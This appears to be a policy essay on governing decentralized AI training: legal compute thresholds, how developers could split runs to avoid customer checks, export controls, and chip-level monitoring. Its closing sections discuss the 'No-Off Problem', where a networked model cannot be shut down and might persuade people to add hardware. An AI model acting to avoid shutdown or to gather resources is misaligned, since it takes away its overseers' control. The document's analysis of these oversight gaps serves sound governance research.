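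A network could therefore cross a fixed legal threshold long before it reaches the frontier. If frontier training compute also grows fivefold a year, the gap will stay as wide as it is now. Around 2028, a network could train a model that counts as a "systemic risk" in the EU but used hundreds of times less compute than the largest models of the day. The model might also be weaker than its FLOP count implies, because training across many nodes wastes some compute.

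The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP also misses some of the world's strongest models, even when one company trains them in the usual way. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. Ball predicted this kind of problem in 2024. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with eight billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks, and OpenAI's o1 models produced better answers by using more computation after training. He doubted that SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the next generation of frontier models, would have covered the first o1 models.

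Compute also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches smaller developers. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to spare them, but that exempts models as capable as the ones it was originally meant to regulate. SB 1047 added a training cost of $100 million to its test to account for falling prices. Applying that test to a decentralized network would have required pricing chips whose owners volunteered them or accepted tokens as payment.

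### Can cloud companies spot a split run?

Know-your-customer rules put the duty on the seller of computing power, so they don't depend on a developer coming forward. SB 1047 would have made cloud companies check any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Since then, a consensus has begun to form around companies adopting and publishing safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which cites US state bills as an example.

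The US Commerce Department also proposed customer checks in 2024, focused on large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Ball asked how a cloud company was supposed to know what a model could do before anyone had trained it. He expected the department to finalize the rule, probably with a compute threshold. The rule was still not final when the Biden administration ended, and in mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks was still moving too slowly.

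Ball objects that any such limit shows people how to avoid it. Checking every customer would be very burdensome, so a rule has to exempt the small ones. Once the exemption is set at a specific number, someone who doesn't want to be identified has "precise instructions" to split the run until each part falls below that number. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting up bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Ball was mainly worried that less familiar developers would do this, rather than OpenAI or another leading company.

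He also admitted that it might never work. In 2024 he didn't know whether a training run could span data centers with different owners or combine different types of hardware. Later networks have done both at modest scale.

The number of providers a customer would need to avoid checks depends on where the government sets the limit. If checks begin at 10^26 FLOP, the same level as the threshold for models, a customer planning a run of that size could avoid them by using two providers. If they begin at 10^24, the customer would need about a hundred, any of which might ask questions. The lower limit would also require checking many more customers who are doing nothing unusual, which is the burden the exemption was supposed to avoid.

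Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think people overstate the danger. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (Transformer, March 2025), they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if each combines all its sites. A government can track the chips that a dozen companies buy.

Developers without enough chips of their own would have to rent them, and cloud companies already collect data on how heavily each customer uses their chips and network. If providers shared this data through a government program, it could still reveal a customer who had split a run among several of them. Building the capacity in secret would also be difficult, because the sites would still be large and connecting them would take a lot of fiber-optic cable and visible construction.

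Kryś and colleagues worry more about structuring, but they don't really contradict this. The parts of a split run have to exchange updates, so a provider could look at how much data a group of machines sends and to which addresses. But each provider sees only its own end of the exchange, so Kryś and colleagues think detection will be hard unless providers share information, citing earlier work by Heim and Janet Egan. The signal may also be faint, since INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and developers could probably disguise such a pattern. Kryś and colleagues want faster work on customer checks, workload monitoring and functions built into chips, all of which they consider preliminary.

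Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for chips that someone rents or buys in bulk, as has been the case for every frontier run so far. A government would still need cooperation from cloud companies abroad, since a customer could do part of a run outside that government's jurisdiction. But a frontier run takes so many chips that there are only a few places to get them.

Their argument is weaker for hardware that thousands of people already own. Nobody rents it out through a cloud company, and a person with one gaming card won't appear on a list of large buyers. For now, the difficulty of gathering enough of these machines protects governments better than any rule does. Covenant-72B falls in between, because the eight B200s that each participant needed are a lot for an individual but an ordinary order for a cloud company.

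Reinforcement learning could weaken the argument further, as *Transformer* acknowledged. The machines exchange updates less often, so developers may not need the large facilities and cables that would reveal the training. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned in the same article that researchers didn't yet understand this kind of training well. Much of the work in a run like INTELLECT-2 is generating answers, which chips also do when they run a finished chatbot. A provider that looked only at how busy the chips were would have trouble distinguishing training from chatbot use.

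### Registering clusters of more than 16 chips

One response to structuring is to set the limit so low that the pieces are of little use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose registering every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. Their draft treaty would also require the clusters to be in declared facilities under international monitoring. Countries would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

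Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly from a calculation. At 8-bit precision and half of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would need

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years, to reach the ban. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the treaty would tolerate some small unmonitored runs. The limit would also spare nearly all hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

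Under the treaty, Covenant-72B would have needed approval, because it used about half the compute at which the ban begins. Each participant's eight B200s have more capacity than 16 H100s, so they would have had to be in a declared facility. Using smaller machines wouldn't avoid this requirement, because Scher and colleagues define a cluster to include chips that are "networked to perform workloads together," wherever they are. A network of home computers could therefore count as one large cluster, and it would then be illegal, since nobody can turn thousands of homes into declared facilities.

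The draft treaty also covers networks that improve somebody else's model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these have been released openly and can't be recalled. The draft therefore bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, a stricter limit than the one for new models.

Finding the chips would be much harder than defining the offense. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews with technicians and informants. In a later MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers could organize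 their hardware to evade registration. Rahman recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and a limit of 16 wouldn't work for long by itself. They estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so the limit would have to fall just as fast to keep the same models out of reach. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be down to a single chip after

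ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

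## Would chip export controls and hardware monitoring still work?

Methods such as DiLoCo change where a developer can put its chips, but they don't reduce the number it needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future. They are probably right about anyone trying to reach the frontier from a country that can't buy the best chips. The controls have much less effect on a worldwide network whose members already own their hardware legally. Most of the chip functions that might let a government monitor or stop such a network don't exist yet.

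### Why the number of chips still matters

At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, about 10^15 operations per second, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 11,600 chips.

Spreading the run over 10,000 nodes could raise that to about 70,000, if the naive sixfold penalty is right. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that works for decentralized groups and would have far more chips to use it on.

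Weaker chips are easier to get. When the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in 2023, it exempted chips for consumer applications and asked only for notification of some exports just below the performance limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

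Pluralis-8B showed that consumer chips can train a model together. But at the rate its 330 nodes worked, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 500,000 nodes, before counting any loss from coordinating so many. Folding@home attracted more devices than that, so the number isn't impossible, but it is about 1,500 times as many as Pluralis-8B used.

A network can also mix different kinds of hardware. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Alexander Long, 2024) describes an early run in which volunteers with assorted consumer devices trained a small language model in 22 days, while a server with eight V100s would have needed more than three months. A developer under export controls could in principle combine weaker imported chips, domestic ones and a few smuggled ones. This gives the developer more chips to choose from but does not increase the work each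 chip can do.

Kryś and colleagues suggest basing export rules more on memory speed and the networking equipment inside a node. That makes sense for DiLoCo, which cuts the traffic between nodes but not between the chips inside each one. This change would matter less for a network like Pluralis's, which splits the model between machines.

### The US rules in late 2026

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The rule requires exporters to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and importers to vet their own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review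 Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

Since then, the rules for chips outside China have become stricter. In May, BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that legitimate data centers could keep using and servicing the chips they had.

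A rule on rented compute that took effect on November 19 requires data centers to get a license before using advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, though most sales to American-owned buyers there are exempt. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the export limits.

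The rule should make it harder for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster in Malaysia. It fits decentralized training poorly because it is aimed at data centers with customers. Participants in Covenant-72B contributed chips to a shared project rather than renting them to a client. And if a network publishes its finished model, a Chinese company can download it without needing access to the chips that trained it.

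Congress may soon go further. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defense package, Faisal reported on December 4. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He gave it on December 3, but none of the bills is law yet.

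A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create a whistleblower program for reporting chip smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026), but it still needed House approval. Smuggling is a real problem, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on the day Scott gave his approval. BIS has so few resources that stopping it has been "almost impossible," according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

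### What a chip could reveal or refuse to do

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would move some of this work into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 governance mechanisms by readiness, from deployable today to speculative. Four of them matter most for a decentralized network.

The simplest form of hardware monitoring is a registry, which would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record each owner from manufacture to disposal. Ansari thinks one could be built soon, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the 14-nanometer generation or better as of 2023. A government could use a registry to look up who owned the eight B200s that a Covenant-72B participant needed, but not what the owner was doing with them. A registry that started with new chips would also miss those already in circulation.

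Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than 300,000 kilometers per second,

distance from server ≤ 300,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass for one in Frankfurt, about 9,000 kilometers away, because its reply to Frankfurt would take at least 60 milliseconds. The chip's owner can add delay to make it look farther away, but not closer. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because someone who stole the key could answer from another machine.

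Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a decentralized network, such a system could show that a node's chips had left the country where they were supposed to be, but not whether they were training a model or with whom.

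The Chip Security Act would not go beyond this kind of monitoring. The bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a lock on where a chip can work, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill. Faisal reported that Nvidia announced a similar requirement of its own on November 30. Specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track processors for government audits. The requirement would not cover people who contribute gaming cards from home.

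Operating licenses would be far more powerful. Each chip would come with a set allowance of computation, and once that ran out, it would need a signed renewal from an authority to continue. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another proposal would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

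Of the four, only this one could stop a decentralized run without the organizer's help. A government could withhold renewals from the participants, but it would first have to identify their chips. Ansari found no working version suitable for governance. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If work began now, the chips would therefore be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Other countries may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can turn off.

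The last idea is to limit which chips can exchange data at high speed. Chips in an approved group would communicate freely, but their links to anything outside it would stay below 1 gigabyte per second. That could keep someone from assembling a conventional frontier cluster out of chips bought for other purposes. It would do almost nothing to a decentralized run like Covenant-72B, whose reported upload speed of 110 megabits per second is about 1/70 of the proposed limit. Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative and reports doubts about its long-term value for this reason. A limit like this could also encourage developers to adopt low-communication methods.

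### The chips already in use

Even a perfect mechanism in next year's chips would not cover the existing stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 100-day run described above needs less than 0.1% of that stock, or about 0.3% with the sixfold penalty. Old chips wear out or become uneconomical as newer ones arrive, but for years there will be enough chips without built-in monitoring to supply a run of that size. A firmware update could add location checks to some chips already sold, since the H100 has a secure area that could run them, but the owners would have to install it.

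Governments could also attach monitoring devices to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide evidence of compliance largely independently of the others. One uses security features in the chip, which could log its activity for confidential analysis. Two use external devices. A network tap would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator said it was running. Analog sensors would measure signals such as power use, so that inspectors could check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done. The remaining three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering.

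Some versions of the taps and sensors would work with chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues designed the system for operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, and deliberately excluded smaller ones. Power meters are reasonable in a data center but would be absurd in every home with a gaming card. Inspectors can also fit devices only to chips they know about. Baker and colleagues list finding "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as a separate job, alongside finding hidden data centers.

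They consider the three layers that rely on people the closest to ready. They expect determined states could get around the technical layers until substantial research is done. Ansari likewise rates physical inspections as deployable now. Other non-technical proposals include rewards for whistleblowers, analysis of trade data and the forensic accounting that Rahman recommends.

### Does this require controlling all computing?

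Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks governing AI compute is a misconceived project. According to Ansari, Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing" and says that governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

The usual answer is that a government only needs to control advanced chips, which very few companies can make, because ordinary computers contribute so little. As of 2023, Taiwan's TSMC dominated the most advanced manufacturing, and Samsung and Intel were its only rivals. This answer is good as long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, but it gets weaker as that number falls. MIRI comes close to conceding Mueller's point when it estimates that its limit would shrink to a single H100 within a few years.

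Chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated either. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in important parts of chipmaking and another that its newest designs are approaching parity with recent Western ones. He also cites a model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the development of the rival's chip industry. Operating licenses could take until the 2030s to become widespread, and by then the manufacturers that governments would rely on to install them might have lost their dominance.

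### Stopping a network that nobody owns

All of this is about preventing or detecting a training run. Long, who works at Pluralis, the startup behind Pluralis-8B, is more worried about what happens afterward. He proposes that a network run its models as well as train them. Each node would hold a piece of the model, and contributors would earn transferable rights to use it. Nobody could extract a working copy for less than the cost of training a new model.

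He calls the main danger the "No-Off Problem." A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model spread across a network keeps working as long as enough nodes stay online to hold it. If the model makes money, participants lose income by leaving, and newcomers have a reason to replace them. A model that could influence people might persuade them to add more hardware.

Long describes one emergency measure, sabotage, in which outsiders could spend heavily to join a training run and contribute bad updates until it failed. This works only if the network checks contributions occasionally and relies on penalties to deter cheating. If checking took little compute and became nearly perfect, the sabotage would fail, and he thinks the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt the communication infrastructure. The better checking Gensyn wants from Verde would therefore make an open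 network more trustworthy for its customers and harder to stop.

Long nevertheless argues that collective training would lower the overall risk from frontier AI. He thinks it would weaken the race between companies, because the largest models would require cooperation and shared ownership. Smaller countries could own part of a model and help decide how to build it instead of depending on American or Chinese companies. Users would know the training data and methods, so it would be harder to hide harmful behavior in the model. Nobody could take the weights away and strip out the safeguards in private, as people can with an open model.

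The point about power is the most persuasive of these. The others depend on more than decentralization. People can know what went into a model without knowing how it will behave, so Long goes too far in saying that public training would remove the entire risk of hidden flaws. His argument about safeguards requires models that nobody can extract. Pluralis-8B was a step toward that, but a network such as Covenant-72B's gives every node a full copy. The argument also assumes that the owners would vote for safety when the unsafe option paid better, and Long's own account of the No-Off Problem gives a good reason to doubt that.

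Kryś and colleagues share his concern about shutdown, though they take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They don't think releasing a model's weights is enough to cause the problem, because running a powerful model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in a data center that a government can reach. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that point of control. They found that people working on decentralized AI recognized the problem but had no clear solution.

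The US government has already shown that it can act quickly when there is a company it can give orders to. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to both models, which became available again on July 1.

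The decentralized projects of 2026 still had someone to receive such an order. Pluralis controlled admission, so an order to it could have stopped anyone new from joining. An order to Covenant AI could have ended the company's involvement, but it couldn't have made the 70 or more participants delete the copies on their machines.
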